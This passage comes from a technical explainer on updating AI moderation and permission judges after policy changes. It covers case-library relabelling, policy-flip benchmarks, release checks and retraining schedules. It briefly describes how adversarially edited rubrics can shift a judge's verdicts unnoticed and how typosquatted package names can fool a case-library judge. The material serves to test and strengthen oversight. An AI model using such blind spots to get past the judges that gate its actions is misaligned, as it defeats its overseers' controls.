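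Cases with subtle violations have higher thresholds, so they affect only very similar posts. Suppose 11 of the 16 cases retrieved for a pill advert qualify to vote, and eight of those are labelled "safe", so the advert stays up. If moderators change six of the eight labels to "violation", the same advert comes down, although neither model has changed.

When a policy changes, the team searches the library for cases that resemble a batch of examples and runs a separate keyword search. Moderators read the results, change labels and reasons where the new rule requires it, and record the changes. The system can use each new label as soon as it is in the library.

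The search doesn't have to find every affected case. Suppose a post has ten eligible neighbours, all of which should have a new label. If moderators have corrected a random 80% of the affected cases, there is a 97% chance that at least six of the ten have the new label. If they have corrected only half, the chance is 38%. The missed cases are unlikely to be random, though. The search by example uses the same embeddings as the judge, so if it misses one unusual group of cases, their old labels may decide the vote on the next post of that kind.

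Updating the system requires no training, but setting it up does. Lu and colleagues trained the summarising model on 100,000 annotated posts, and their main library had 40,000 labelled cases. A company with few past decisions would get much less from this method. With only 1,000 cases, the average F1 score across the four risk levels was 64.0, compared with 83.8 for the full library.

### CaseLaw's test with 10,000 changed labels

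Lu and colleagues tested the system on 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which 20 moderators sorted into four risk levels from safe to high. The researchers then introduced four exemptions, for personal sadness about relationships, constructive views, legal or safety information, and factual accounts of one individual. These changed the labels of 10,000 posts (20%) but not the posts themselves. They used 40,000 posts for training, 5,000 for adjusting the systems and 5,000 for the final test.

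The table gives precision and recall averaged equally over the four risk levels. I have left out two weaker systems:

| System | New labels after the policy change | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | Not reported | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |
| Class-RAG, a fine-tuned model that also reads stored examples | Not reported | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
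| Prompted model with an unrevised library | None | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 |
| CaseLaw | Affected library cases re-labelled | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, while the others lost more than ten. The unrevised library did especially badly on mid-risk posts, where its precision fell from 64.6 to 47.6 and its recall from 63.4 to 47.0.

The systems don't appear to have received equal amounts of new labelling. If the changed labels were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases in CaseLaw's library needed correcting. The prompted model with the unrevised library received none of these corrections, by design. The paper doesn't report whether the researchers retrained the fine-tuned model on the revised labels, but a rough calculation suggests they didn't.

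After the change, the fine-tuned model and Class-RAG both scored about what one would expect from an outdated judge. The fine-tuned model's recall was 76.6% before the change. Without an update, it should still be right about as often on the 80% of posts whose labels stayed the same, which contributes 61.3 points. On the other 20%, it could be right only where it used to be wrong, which adds at most 4.7 points. Its recall should therefore fall between 61% and 66%, and it was 65.6%. The same calculation gives 63% to 67% for Class-RAG, which scored 66.1%. These ranges are rough because average recall only approximates overall accuracy, and the affected posts may have been harder than the rest.

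The experiment is therefore good evidence that re-labelling a case library can update a judge, and that the judge performs worse if the library is left unchanged, but it is weak evidence that a case library is better than retraining. Before the change, when every system had current labels, CaseLaw's precision was 7.4 points higher than the fine-tuned model's. Afterwards the lead was 17.8 points, but unequal labelling could account for most of the increase. A fairer test would retrain the fine-tuned model on the same 40,000 posts with the same corrected labels, and compare how long each update took.

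All four exemptions also loosened the policy, so the experiment doesn't show how well CaseLaw would handle a tightening. A new ban on something unlike any stored case might work well at first, because a post with no similar cases goes to a person. A ban on something common, such as the diet pill, would leave many old cases in the library labelled "safe", and any that the search missed would still count towards keeping the adverts up.

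### Keeping the case library usable

A policy change can unbalance the labels in a library. When Lu and colleagues made the most common label eight times as frequent as the rarest, without changing the library's size, the average F1 score fell from 83.8 to 69.3. The lowest recall for any label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. Loosening a policy moves cases from higher risk levels to lower ones, so after a large change the team may need to add more examples of what is still forbidden.

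Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. When three-quarters of the cases belonged to groups of near-duplicates, the F1 score was 69.5. After the diet-pill ban, the temporary review queue might produce 2,000 pill adverts a day, many with almost the same wording. Adding them all would teach the judge little, and a mistaken decision copied across fifty of them could win every vote on similar adverts. The team should add a few of each kind, along with permitted adverts that look similar.

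CaseLaw's library also grows from decisions made in daily use. Moderators check a sample from each batch, and the batch can enter the library if at least 95% of the sampled labels agree with their judgment under the current policy. This check catches batches with widespread errors but can miss an outdated rule. If a policy change affects 2% of cases, a batch with all of those labels wrong and every other label right has 98% agreement and would normally pass. After a policy change, moderators should therefore check the affected kind of case separately before admitting a batch.

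The library also depends on what the summaries record. Suppose a new rule allows an advert for a medicine only if the seller has a pharmacy licence. If the summaries leave out the licence, licensed and unlicensed adverts have almost the same embedding, and changing labels can't separate them. The engineers would have to change the summarising model and reprocess every stored case, which is the kind of work the system is meant to avoid.

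### Matching the method to the change

The methods compare roughly as follows for the diet-pill ban, assuming that the company already has a judge of the relevant kind and 100,000 stored cases, of which a search returns 8,000:

| Method | Human decisions needed | Time before the new rule applies | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels and retrain | About 8,000, to correct 2,000 labels | Days or weeks | Missed old labels preserve the old answer |
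| Add a question | Enough to test it, and more if it performs badly | Hours, or longer if the model needs training | The model misses most violations of a new kind |
| Edit the rule text | Enough to test it | Hours | The edit has too little effect or changes other verdicts |
| Re-label stored cases | Up to 8,000, starting with the clearest | Days, with gradual improvement | Missed or duplicated cases win the vote |

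A company can combine these methods. On the first day, it could edit the policy text that one judge reads and have reviewers check that judge's verdicts on affected cases. The reviewers' decisions could then correct the training labels of a faster classifier, which would take over most of the work a few weeks later. The labels should be the reviewers' own decisions, because a classifier trained on the first judge's unchecked verdicts would also learn that judge's misreadings.

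For a permission judge, exact facts such as the name of a banned software package belong in the rule text or an ordinary block list. A case library handles them poorly because attackers sometimes give a malicious package a name that differs by one letter from the name of a popular package. A request to install the fake package would look almost identical to hundreds of approved requests for the real one, and those cases could outweigh the single case that forbids it.

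Stored cases are more useful when reviewers know what they want but can't yet put it into words. The security reviewers who have become warier of unknown publishers may disagree about what makes a publisher suspicious but agree on most requests. Once the people in charge of the rules have approved the stricter practice, the company can add the reviewers' decisions to a library immediately and later use them as examples for drafting the rule.

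## Testing whether the updated judge follows the new rule

Measuring an updated judge's accuracy on recent cases may not show whether it follows the new rule. In the running example, an outdated judge still agrees with the overseers on 93.2% of requests, compared with 95% for a correctly updated one, and that gap is easy to miss. An update could also raise overall accuracy by improving the judge on unrelated requests while leaving its old answers to the affected ones unchanged.

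Testing only the affected cases helps, but when the rule is tightened, the correct verdict in all of them is "block", so a judge that blocks everything would score 100%. A better test is to check whether the judge's verdict changes when the rule changes.

### The policy-flip test

A policy flip is a pair of tests in which the case stays the same and two policies require opposite verdicts. The judge gets credit only if both verdicts are right. Suppose a platform bans adverts for a diet pill and lifts its ban on adverts for home blood tests. The engineers show the judge four adverts, each under the old policy and then under the new one, but the judge ignores the policy:

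| Advert | Right verdict, old policy | Right verdict, new policy | Judge's verdict both times | Verdicts right | Flip right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pill advert | Allow | Block | Block | 1 of 2 | No |
| Second pill advert | Allow | Block | Allow | 1 of 2 | No |
| First blood-test advert | Block | Allow | Block | 1 of 2 | No |
| Second blood-test advert | Block | Allow | Allow | 1 of 2 | No |

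The judge has an accuracy of 50% and a flip score of zero. Tossing a coin for each verdict would also give 50% accuracy, but would get a quarter of the flips right. A flip score near zero therefore usually means that the judge is giving the same verdict when it should change.

If a judge gets a share a of the verdicts in such pairs right, its flip score lies between 2a − 1 and a. A judge with 75% accuracy could therefore get anywhere from 50% to 75% of the flips right, depending on how many of its mistakes fall in the same pairs.

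A judge with a trained-in policy can't switch between two texts, so the engineers take the first verdict from the old model and the second from the retrained one.

### Results for image judges

*PolicyShiftGuard* includes a benchmark of this kind, called PolicyShiftBench. It has 2,000 test instances, made from 265 images and 28 policies on subjects such as nudity, violence and privacy. For 262 of the images, the right answer is "block" in some instances and "pass" in others.

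The researchers didn't ask anyone to label an image separately under every policy. Three AI models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a recognisable face, and a majority vote settled disagreements. Explicit rules then turned these facts into verdicts. Two of the privacy rules are:

- Social media: block if the image shows an identity document or bank card, OR a phone number or address.
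- Street view: block if it shows any of those, OR a recognisable face, OR a vehicle's number plate.

A selfie passes under the first rule but fails under the second, and anyone can trace the difference to the clause about faces. The method depends on the models describing the image correctly. People who judged the images themselves without seeing the labels agreed with 88% of the labels in one half of the benchmark and 90% in the other.

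To calculate the flip score, the researchers group the instances by image and risk category. Within each group, they take every pair of instances with opposite right answers:

s = (pairs with both verdicts right) / (all such pairs)

The final score is the average of s over all groups. If three policies permit an image and two forbid it, there are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs. A judge that is right about all three permissions and one of the two prohibitions has 80% accuracy but gets only three of the six pairs right, so s is 50%.

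The averages over both halves of the benchmark include these:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Flip score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1 | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 can mislead when a judge blocks nearly everything. If half the instances are violations, a judge that blocks everything catches every violation, and half of its blocks are right, which gives an F1 score of 67. On the first half of the benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had an accuracy of 50.0, an F1 of 65.9 and a flip score of 2.0, almost exactly what constant blocking would produce.

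Reasoning before answering helped some general models. It raised the flip score of Qwen3.5-35B from 18.6 to 29.8, but also raised the average time per image from about 0.1 seconds to 13 seconds. Newer general models may do better than those in the table, but the scores still show that a model can be good at recognising risky images and bad at applying a particular policy to them.

### Training a judge on matched pairs

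PolicyShiftGuard-7B started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had a flip score of 4.8. The researchers first trained it on many combinations of policies, then on matched pairs in which one policy blocks an image and another permits it. Ordinary training treats the two halves of a pair as separate examples. The researchers added a penalty that compares them:

loss = max(0, m − [s(unsafe | blocking policy) − s(unsafe | permitting policy)])

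Here s is the model's score for the answer "unsafe", and m is the minimum gap the researchers want between the two scores. A model that ignores the policy gives both halves the same score, so its penalty is always m. If m is 1 and the scores are 3.0 and 1.5, the gap is 1.5, which exceeds m, so the penalty is zero.

Without this penalty, the 7B model's average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, and the 3B model's from 66.7 to 56.1. The 7B model had scored 72.9 before the second stage of training, so training on the matched cases without the penalty made it worse. Engineers who add matched cases to a training set should therefore check that the judge has improved.

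The trained models also did worse on unfamiliar policies. The 7B model's F1 fell from 86.8 on the policies it had trained on to 67.0 on held-out policies, and the 3B model's fell from 85.6 to 47.8. The held-out scores are more relevant to a rule change, because a newly written rule is unlikely to have been in the training data.

The 7B model's flip score fell much less, from 73.8 to 70.4. On the held-back policies, the flip score was slightly higher than the model's accuracy of 69.9. That could not happen if both figures gave every verdict the same weight, but the flip score counts each group equally, however many instances it contains. Someone testing a rule change should therefore look at the results for the changed clause as well as the average.

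### Five policies for the same images

A judge also has to notice the facts that matter under the policy. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* with SafeEditBench, a set of about 60 pairs of images. They made each pair by using an image editor to remove only the harmful part of an unsafe picture, for instance by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled the images under five policies. All the images are allowed under the most permissive policy, L1, and 59% are unsafe under the strictest, L5, which forbids even a kiss.

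The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one policy at a time and tested it on all five. The scores are F1, except for L1, where no image is unsafe and the score is accuracy:

| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuned on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |

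Fine-tuning on L1 taught the model to answer "safe" every time, so it scored perfectly on that policy and failed completely on the others. The same could happen to a platform's judge if the platform loosens a rule and retrains it only on newly permitted cases, so the training set also needs examples of what is still forbidden.

The evidence of a collapse after training on L5 is much weaker. Scores on L1 and L2 fell by only 6.8 and 1.4 points, which Piao and colleagues describe as severe drops, and scores on L3 and L4 rose slightly. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct verdicts on its own answers, avoided the collapse on L1, but it taught the model little about L1, where accuracy rose by less than three points.

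### Text guardrails and their shortcuts

For text, two common benchmarks are DynaBench, which Hoover and colleagues built for DynaGuard, and PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether an AI agent's actions on the web broke a policy. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, tested several judges on both. Their own model, UniGuard, has only 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 safety cases rewritten in different formats, such as a conversation or a log of an agent's actions. The F1 scores were:

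| Model | DynaBench | PolicyGuardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.2 | 59.5 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| PolicyGuard-4B | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.3 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |

UniGuard nearly matches GPT-5.2 on DynaBench, and its confidence is more reliable than the other small models' confidence. On PolicyGuardBench, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 10 points, compared with 46 for DynaGuard-4B. The size of this gap matters to a team that sends low-confidence cases to people.

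The F1 scores are weaker evidence that these models follow a changed policy. UniGuard's training rewarded it for treating different versions of the same case alike, but didn't compare one case under two opposing policies. UniGuard scored higher on DynaBench than the model it started from, which scored 56.7, but this improvement may come from recognising violations better in general.

A judge can score well on DynaBench without reading the policy, because most of the answers can be guessed from the conversations alone. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) found that a model which only counts words, and never sees the policy, can separate the benchmark's violations from its permitted conversations almost perfectly. Its AUROC was 0.982, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

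PolicyGuardBench has a smaller problem. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) found 279 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, and no judge can be right about both labels for the same input. These groups contain 780 of the 59,997 records, or 1.3%, so they can't explain the large differences between models.

A policy-flip test has a possible shortcut too. Since the case stays the same, a judge could pass by blocking whenever the policy sounds strict. Sadhu and colleagues prevented this by combining two rules with two cases. For example, one rule might require a company to delete customer records within 90 days, while another requires it to keep them for at least 90:

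| Rule | Company deletes after 30 days | Company deletes after 400 days |
|---|---|---|
| Delete within 90 days | Complies | Violates |
| Keep for at least 90 days | Violates | Complies |

Neither the rule nor the case alone is enough to predict the answer. The researchers made 200 sets like this and counted a set as correct only if all four verdicts were right. Guessing would get 6.25% of sets right, and the guard model introduced in *LPG* got 1%. A general language model got none right when it had to answer immediately, but about 74% when it could reason step by step. The 74% figure comes from only 40 sets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 85%.

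Another test showed that a judge can cite the right rule and still not apply it. The researchers replaced the rule that a case had broken with a version that permitted the case. The guard model from *LPG* changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, although it correctly identified the position of the relevant rule in the list more than 90% of the time.

These benchmarks all compare written policies at one moment, and none follows a single institution while its rules, reviewers and judge change over several years. A good flip score shows that a judge can switch between two written policies, but it could still be wrong because of old labels in its training data or a new way of reading an unchanged clause. When reviewers become stricter without writing anything down, there is no second text to give the judge, so engineers have to test it on cases that reviewers have recently decided differently.

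### Rubric edits that pass a benchmark

Even a carefully checked edit can change verdicts that the check didn't cover. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, studied language models that compare two answers using a written rubric. They found that an edit to the rubric can preserve the judge's agreement with human labels on a benchmark but reduce it on other material. The changes tended in one direction, so they were more than random noise.

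Reading the edited rubric may not reveal the problem, since people who compared the old and new texts tended to prefer the new ones. Testing on a second benchmark reduced the shift in some settings but not all. The researchers deliberately looked for edits with this effect, so their results don't measure how often it happens by accident. Even so, the results show that a team should test a new rule text on the kinds of cases the judge will receive, including cases that nobody used when writing the edit.

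### A release check

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for changing a permission judge. The changed judge must block certain forbidden actions, return verdicts the system can read, and keep approving a list of permitted actions chosen in advance. A newly approved action elsewhere can't make up for the loss of one on the list. In one of the paper's tests, a change to the judge's answer format gained 13 correct approvals but lost two, including the handover of a clinical task, and the gains would not help a hospital that relied on that handover.

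Their results also show why unreadable answers should be counted separately. With one answer format, none of 80 forbidden actions went through, but the judge correctly refused only 22 of them. The system blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the judge's answer. The same fault stopped permitted actions, and only 10 of 80 went ahead.

Suppose a company makes two changes to the policy its permission judge reads. It forbids agents to install software packages that aren't on an approved list, which affects 1,500 requests a day. It also lets its security agent disconnect a compromised server without waiting for a manager, which affects 500. Before looking at any results, the engineers set these limits:

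| Check | Cases | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly forbidden installations, right under both texts | 100 | At least 85 | 91, pass |
| Newly permitted disconnections, right under both texts | 100 | At least 85 | 62, fail |
| Similar requests that the changes don't affect, right under the new text | 200 | At least 185 | 191, pass |
| Other unaffected requests, right before and wrong now | 1,000 | At most 5 | 4, pass |
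| Permissions that must survive | 30 | All 30 | 30, pass |
| Same verdict with the rules in five different orders | 200 | At least 195 | 197, pass |
| Unreadable answers in any check | All | None | None, pass |
| Fresh requests, agreement with reviewers | 500 | At least 460 | 472, pass |

A judge that is right 95% of the time under each text should get between 90% and 95% of the flips right. The passing score of 85 allows for chance variation. A judge with a true flip rate of 90% would pass about 96% of the time, while one with a true flip rate of 75% would pass about 1% of the time.

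The similar requests include installing an approved package and disconnecting a healthy server, which still needs a manager's permission. A judge that had learned to block every installation or allow every disconnection would get at least one of these wrong.

The limit for other unaffected requests has to be much tighter because there are 98,000 of them a day. If the update introduced errors on 1.8% of them, it would cause about as many errors as it was meant to fix. The engineers should first run the judge twice with the old text to see how many verdicts change by chance.

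For the order check, the engineers move only rules whose order doesn't matter under the policy. If the policy tells the judge to apply the first rule that matches, changing the order could correctly change the verdict. Sensitivity to order is a risk. When *PolicyShiftGuard* shuffled the policies and changed their labels during the first stage of training, the 7B model's average F1 rose from 65.7 to 72.9.

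Reviewers decide the 500 fresh requests without seeing the judge's verdicts. This sample can reveal a large problem that the engineers didn't think to test for, but it can't show that the update worked, because the old judge would also pass, agreeing with the reviewers on about 466 of the 500. Reviewers should therefore also decide some fresh installations and disconnections, in case the engineers misread the new rules when they labelled the test cases.

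The update fails, even though overall agreement has risen to 94.4%. The judge was right about 97 of the 100 disconnections under the old text but only 64 under the new one. At that rate it would wrongly refuse 180 a day. The random sample had almost no chance of revealing this because it would contain only two or three disconnections.

The company doesn't have to delay the ban on unapproved packages. It can start using the new text while people decide all 500 daily disconnection requests. Two reviewers could handle these at 300 decisions each per day, with some cover at night. Meanwhile, the engineers can rewrite the clause on disconnections. They should test the new wording on a different set of 100, since they will have used the first set to find out what went wrong. They should then repeat the other checks, because the rewrite could change those verdicts too.

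## Deciding how often to return to human decisions

A judge that passes its release check starts to go out of date again as soon as the overseers' standards change. Re-anchoring means collecting current human decisions and bringing the judge back into agreement with them. Daily re-anchoring would usually cost more than it saves, but re-anchoring once a year could leave the judge wrong for months.

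Checking a judge against human decisions takes much less work than updating it. A check needs an audit sample of perhaps 200 human decisions, if the engineers choose the groups well. An update needs new labels for the affected cases, a retrained model or an edited policy, and another round of release tests. A company that audits its judge only when it is about to retrain it will therefore check too rarely. Re-scoring frozen anchors, as Li does, takes even less work than an audit but detects only changes in the judge.

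### How long to wait when standards drift slowly

The following rule is the author's own calculation, with invented prices. Suppose the overseers' standards change slowly and steadily, so that each day the judge gets a further share d of its N daily cases wrong. With N = 100,000 and d = 0.0001, it makes 10 extra errors on the first day after an update, 20 on the second and 30 on the third. Each error costs e, and each update costs c and removes all the extra errors.

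If the engineers update the judge every T days, the extra errors climb from zero to about NdT a day and average half of that. The daily cost is then

c/T + eNdT/2

The first term is the cost of updates, which falls as the interval gets longer. The second is the cost of errors, which rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(eNd))

If an update costs $5,000 and an error costs $0.50, then eNd is $5 and the best interval is √2,000, or about 45 days. At that interval the company spends about $112 a day on updates and loses another $112 a day to errors.

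| Change to the starting values | Best interval |
|---|---|
| None | 45 days |
| Drift four times as fast, or errors four times as costly | 22 days |
| Drift a quarter as fast, or errors a quarter as costly | 89 days |
| Updates four times as costly | 89 days |
| Updates cost $200, because the engineers only edit and test the policy text | 9 days |

A fourfold change in any one value only halves or doubles the interval, so rough estimates are good enough. Choosing the wrong interval also adds fairly little cost. Updating every 30 days would cost $242 a day instead of $224, and updating every 90 days would cost $280.

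After 45 days, the extra errors since the last update have cost about $5,000 in total, the same as an update. These two costs are equal at the best interval, whatever the values are. Engineers who don't know d in advance can therefore keep a running total of the estimated losses and update the judge when the total reaches the cost of an update.

The same reasoning applies to how often the company should check its judge. Suppose that once a year reviewers change their standard without telling anyone, and the judge makes 1,800 extra errors a day, as in the running example. Those errors cost $900 a day until someone notices. If a check costs $200 and always finds the change, the best interval between checks is √(2 × 200 × 365/900), or about 13 days. If such changes happen four times a year, the best interval is about six days. The company should therefore check its judge every week or two, but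 update it only about every six weeks unless a check finds a problem.

### Where the rule fails

The 45-day interval suits slow drift but is far too long for a sudden change. At a loss of $900 a day, a $5,000 update pays for itself in under six days. A company that waited for its next scheduled update would wait about 22 days on average and lose about $20,000. When the overseers announce a new rule, the engineers should start the update at once.

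One exception is a rule that may not last. Beytur, Vikalo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift*, study how to spend a limited training budget when the right answers change in jumps. In their model, each jump pushes the error up, and training then brings it down, quickly at first and more slowly later. They prove that the best plan always trains either at the maximum rate or not at all. When to train depends on the mean residual life, the average time a standard still has to run once it has lasted t days:

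m(t) = E[Y − t | Y > t]

Here Y is the standard's total lifetime. If m(t) falls with age, as it would for a rule that a company rewrites every January, the best plan is to train at full speed right after the change and then stop. That plan is no longer the best if m(t) rises with age, as it may for emergency instructions if overseers withdraw many of them within days but keep the rest for years. A company could then have people decide the affected cases for the first week or two, and retrain the judge only if the instruction is still in force.

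Beytur and colleagues assume that data on the new standard is available immediately. For a learned judge, that data doesn't exist until reviewers have decided some cases under the new rule, which is another reason to begin with human review.

The value of d is also hard to measure. At the starting value, drift adds only 0.45 percentage points of error in 45 days, while chance typically moves the difference between two audits of 1,000 cases by about one point. A practical solution is to keep an old version of the judge, without updating it, and score it on every new audit sample. Its extra errors would build up to about 3.7 points after a year. Harder incoming cases would also raise this figure, but an update would have to deal with those too.

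An average cost per error can hide a rare but very expensive mistake. Suppose 999 errors in 1,000 cost 10 cents each and the other costs $2,000 because the judge let an agent install malicious software. The average is then $2.10, and the best interval between updates is 22 days. Without the expensive errors, the best interval would be 100 days. The company should update the judge frequently on the clauses about software installation and less often on the others.

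Overseers can't sensibly put a price on some harms, such as missing a credible threat against a child. They can set a limit on errors instead. If they will accept at most 100 extra errors a day, and the daily number rises by 10 each day after an update, the engineers have to update the judge every 10 days, however expensive that is. For the most serious decisions, even one extra error may be too many, and people should keep deciding those cases themselves.

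### Measuring the cost of an outdated model

In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) compare the cost of retraining with the "staleness cost", the loss from keeping an old model. They point out that a model's errors matter only if they affect the cases it has to decide. Suppose an estate agent's customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the agent's price model becomes wrong about flats, but retraining it would hardly help those customers.

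To measure this, they use a set D of recent labelled examples. For a new case q and a model M, the staleness cost is

ψ(q, D, M) = (1/|D|) × Σ sim(q, x) × ℓ(M, x, y)

The sum covers every example x in D with its correct label y. ℓ is 1 if the model gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise, and sim measures how similar the example is to the new case. An error on a very similar example counts almost fully, and an error on an unrelated one hardly counts. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis add up the results for all the new cases, then subtract the same total for the model's training data. Without this subtraction, the method might retrain a model because customers had started asking harder questions, even if the right answers had not changed and a new model would do no better.

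They express the cost of retraining in errors. In the example above, a $5,000 update equals 10,000 errors at $0.50 each. Their algorithm, CARA, has three versions. One retrains when the current staleness cost passes a limit, another when the total staleness cost since the last retraining passes a limit, and the third at a fixed interval. Each version uses the limit or interval that would have cost the least on past data.

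The researchers compared CARA with two drift detectors, ADWIN and the Drift Detection Method, retraining the model whenever a detector raised an alarm. They also calculated the cheapest possible schedule in hindsight. Both detectors retrained more often than this schedule in eight of nine tests. The results for predicting whether electricity prices would rise or fall, averaged over a range of retraining costs, were:

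| Method | Retrainings | Accuracy | Cost above the cheapest schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest schedule in hindsight | 2.4 | 71% | 0% |
| CARA, limit on current staleness | 2.4 | 68% | 8% |
| Drift Detection Method | 11.6 | 73% | 157% |
| ADWIN | 20.0 | 72% | 286% |

The detectors gave slightly better accuracy but needed five to eight times as many retrainings. The exception was the airline test, where the most economical schedule retrained 25 times and the Drift Detection Method only 11. The evidence behind an alarm can be strong even when the extra errors do too little harm to justify an update.

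The similarity measure could be a weakness for a learned judge. A banned diet pill and a permitted one may have almost identical adverts, so errors on one would count heavily towards the estimated loss from errors on the other.

### Forecasting whether an update will pay

CARA sets its limits once, from past data. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, instead forecast how future models will perform and revise the forecast as results come in. They divide time into T periods and choose whether to retrain in each. If R is the number of retrainings, the total cost is

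eN × (αR + Σ pe_{r(t),t}), summed from t = 1 to T

Here N is the number of cases in a period, r(t) is the period in which the engineers last trained the model, and pe_{r(t),t} is the share of cases it gets wrong in period t. The ratio α = c/(eN) is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. With the starting values and one-day periods, α is 0.1, so retraining once costs as much as getting 10% of a day's cases wrong.

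They also give an upper limit on how many retrainings the best schedule can contain. Let L be the most that the error rate can differ between two models trained one period apart and tested on the same cases. Then

R ≤ T − √(α/L)

With α = 0.1 and L = 0.0001, the square root is about 32. If the company plans to replace its judge in 30 days, the limit is below zero and no update is worthwhile. Over a year, the limit is 333 updates, while the square-root rule suggests about eight. The limit is therefore more useful for ruling out retraining over a short period than for setting a schedule.

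The formula's limit can also be slightly too low when retraining costs little. Suppose there is only one period, and a retraining that costs 0.01 would reduce the error rate by 0.1. The retraining is worthwhile, but the formula rules it out because it gives a limit of 0.68 retrainings.

Regol and colleagues choose a retraining schedule with a method they call UPF. It starts with the error rates of a few past models, each tested on the periods after its training, which gave 21 results in their main tests. A simple regression then predicts the error rate from the date of training, the date of use, the time between them and how much the incoming data has recently changed. UPF uses these forecasts to estimate the total cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model. Because the forecasts are uncertain, it compares the 95th percentiles of the two costs and chooses the option with the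 lower one. A team that scores old versions of its judge on every audit would already have the data UPF needs.

The researchers tested UPF on seven datasets with eight decision periods each. On the electricity data, the average results were:

| Method | Retrainings when costly (α = 0.9) | Total cost | Retrainings when cheap (α = 0.1) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN, 5% significance level | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
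| CARA, limit on current staleness | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Cheapest schedule in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN doesn't use retraining cost, so it retrained equally often whether the cost was high or low. That was too often when the cost was high and not often enough when it was low. UPF retrained more often when the cost was low, but still less than half as often as it should have.

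Over the whole range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets, and CARA's was slightly lower on the seventh, a flight-delay dataset. Some of the differences were tiny. On a dataset of genuine and fake reviews, UPF scored 0.1293 and CARA scored 0.1294. The most relevant dataset here is an artificial one called "circles", because its correct labels change while the distribution of cases stays the same. UPF's cost there was 8% lower than CARA's. But the boundary between the two labels moves by the same small step each period, which makes it easy to forecast. A company's next rule change may be nothing like its last, in which case the error rates of old judges would not help to predict it.

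UPF also needs a value for α, which companies may find hard to estimate. On the one dataset where Regol and colleagues tested inaccurate estimates, the estimate had to be far off before the total cost rose by more than 1%. Overestimating α did more harm than underestimating it.

### Calendars, alarms and rule changes

In practice, most teams choose between updating on fixed dates and updating when an alarm goes off. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared the two in 3,933 simulated runs. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and the old model stayed in use while a new one was in preparation. The calendar schedule spread its retrainings evenly. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a fixed threshold, and the other was ADWIN. On artificial data, the accuracy after the right answers changed was:

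| Schedule | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule worked best after sudden and gradual changes. Retraining in response to alarms worked better only when the right answers kept switching back and forth, and that difference could be due to chance. The error threshold often responded to noise and used up most of its allowed retrainings before the change happened. ADWIN barely detected gradual changes and left most of its allowed retrainings unused.

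An older experiment found the reverse. In *A Framework for Monitoring and Retraining Language Models in Real-World Applications*, Kasundra, Schulz and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to label legal documents at Thomson Reuters, then simulated its use during 2019 and 2020. The calendar schedule retrained the model every six months. The alarm schedule checked it weekly on the latest four weeks of documents and retrained it when its score stayed more than 5% below the original for four checks in a row. The alarm schedule's average score was one to three points higher in all four comparisons. In two of these, it also retrained the model at least three times as often. In the other two, both schedules retrained the model three times, so better timing probably helped.

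The two results are compatible. In Kasundra and colleagues' data, the score fell sharply soon after the model went into use, so a six-month schedule was too slow. Dasari limited the number of retrainings, so every false alarm wasted one, while the calendar schedule always had about half of its retrainings left when the change came. Both studies also had the correct label for every case, whereas someone auditing a judge has labels for only a small sample.

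Both alarms would need adjusting to suit the running example. Kasundra and colleagues' alarm goes off after a 5% relative drop, which here means a fall from 95% agreement to 90.25%. The rule change lowers agreement only to 93.2%, so that alarm would be unlikely ever to go off.

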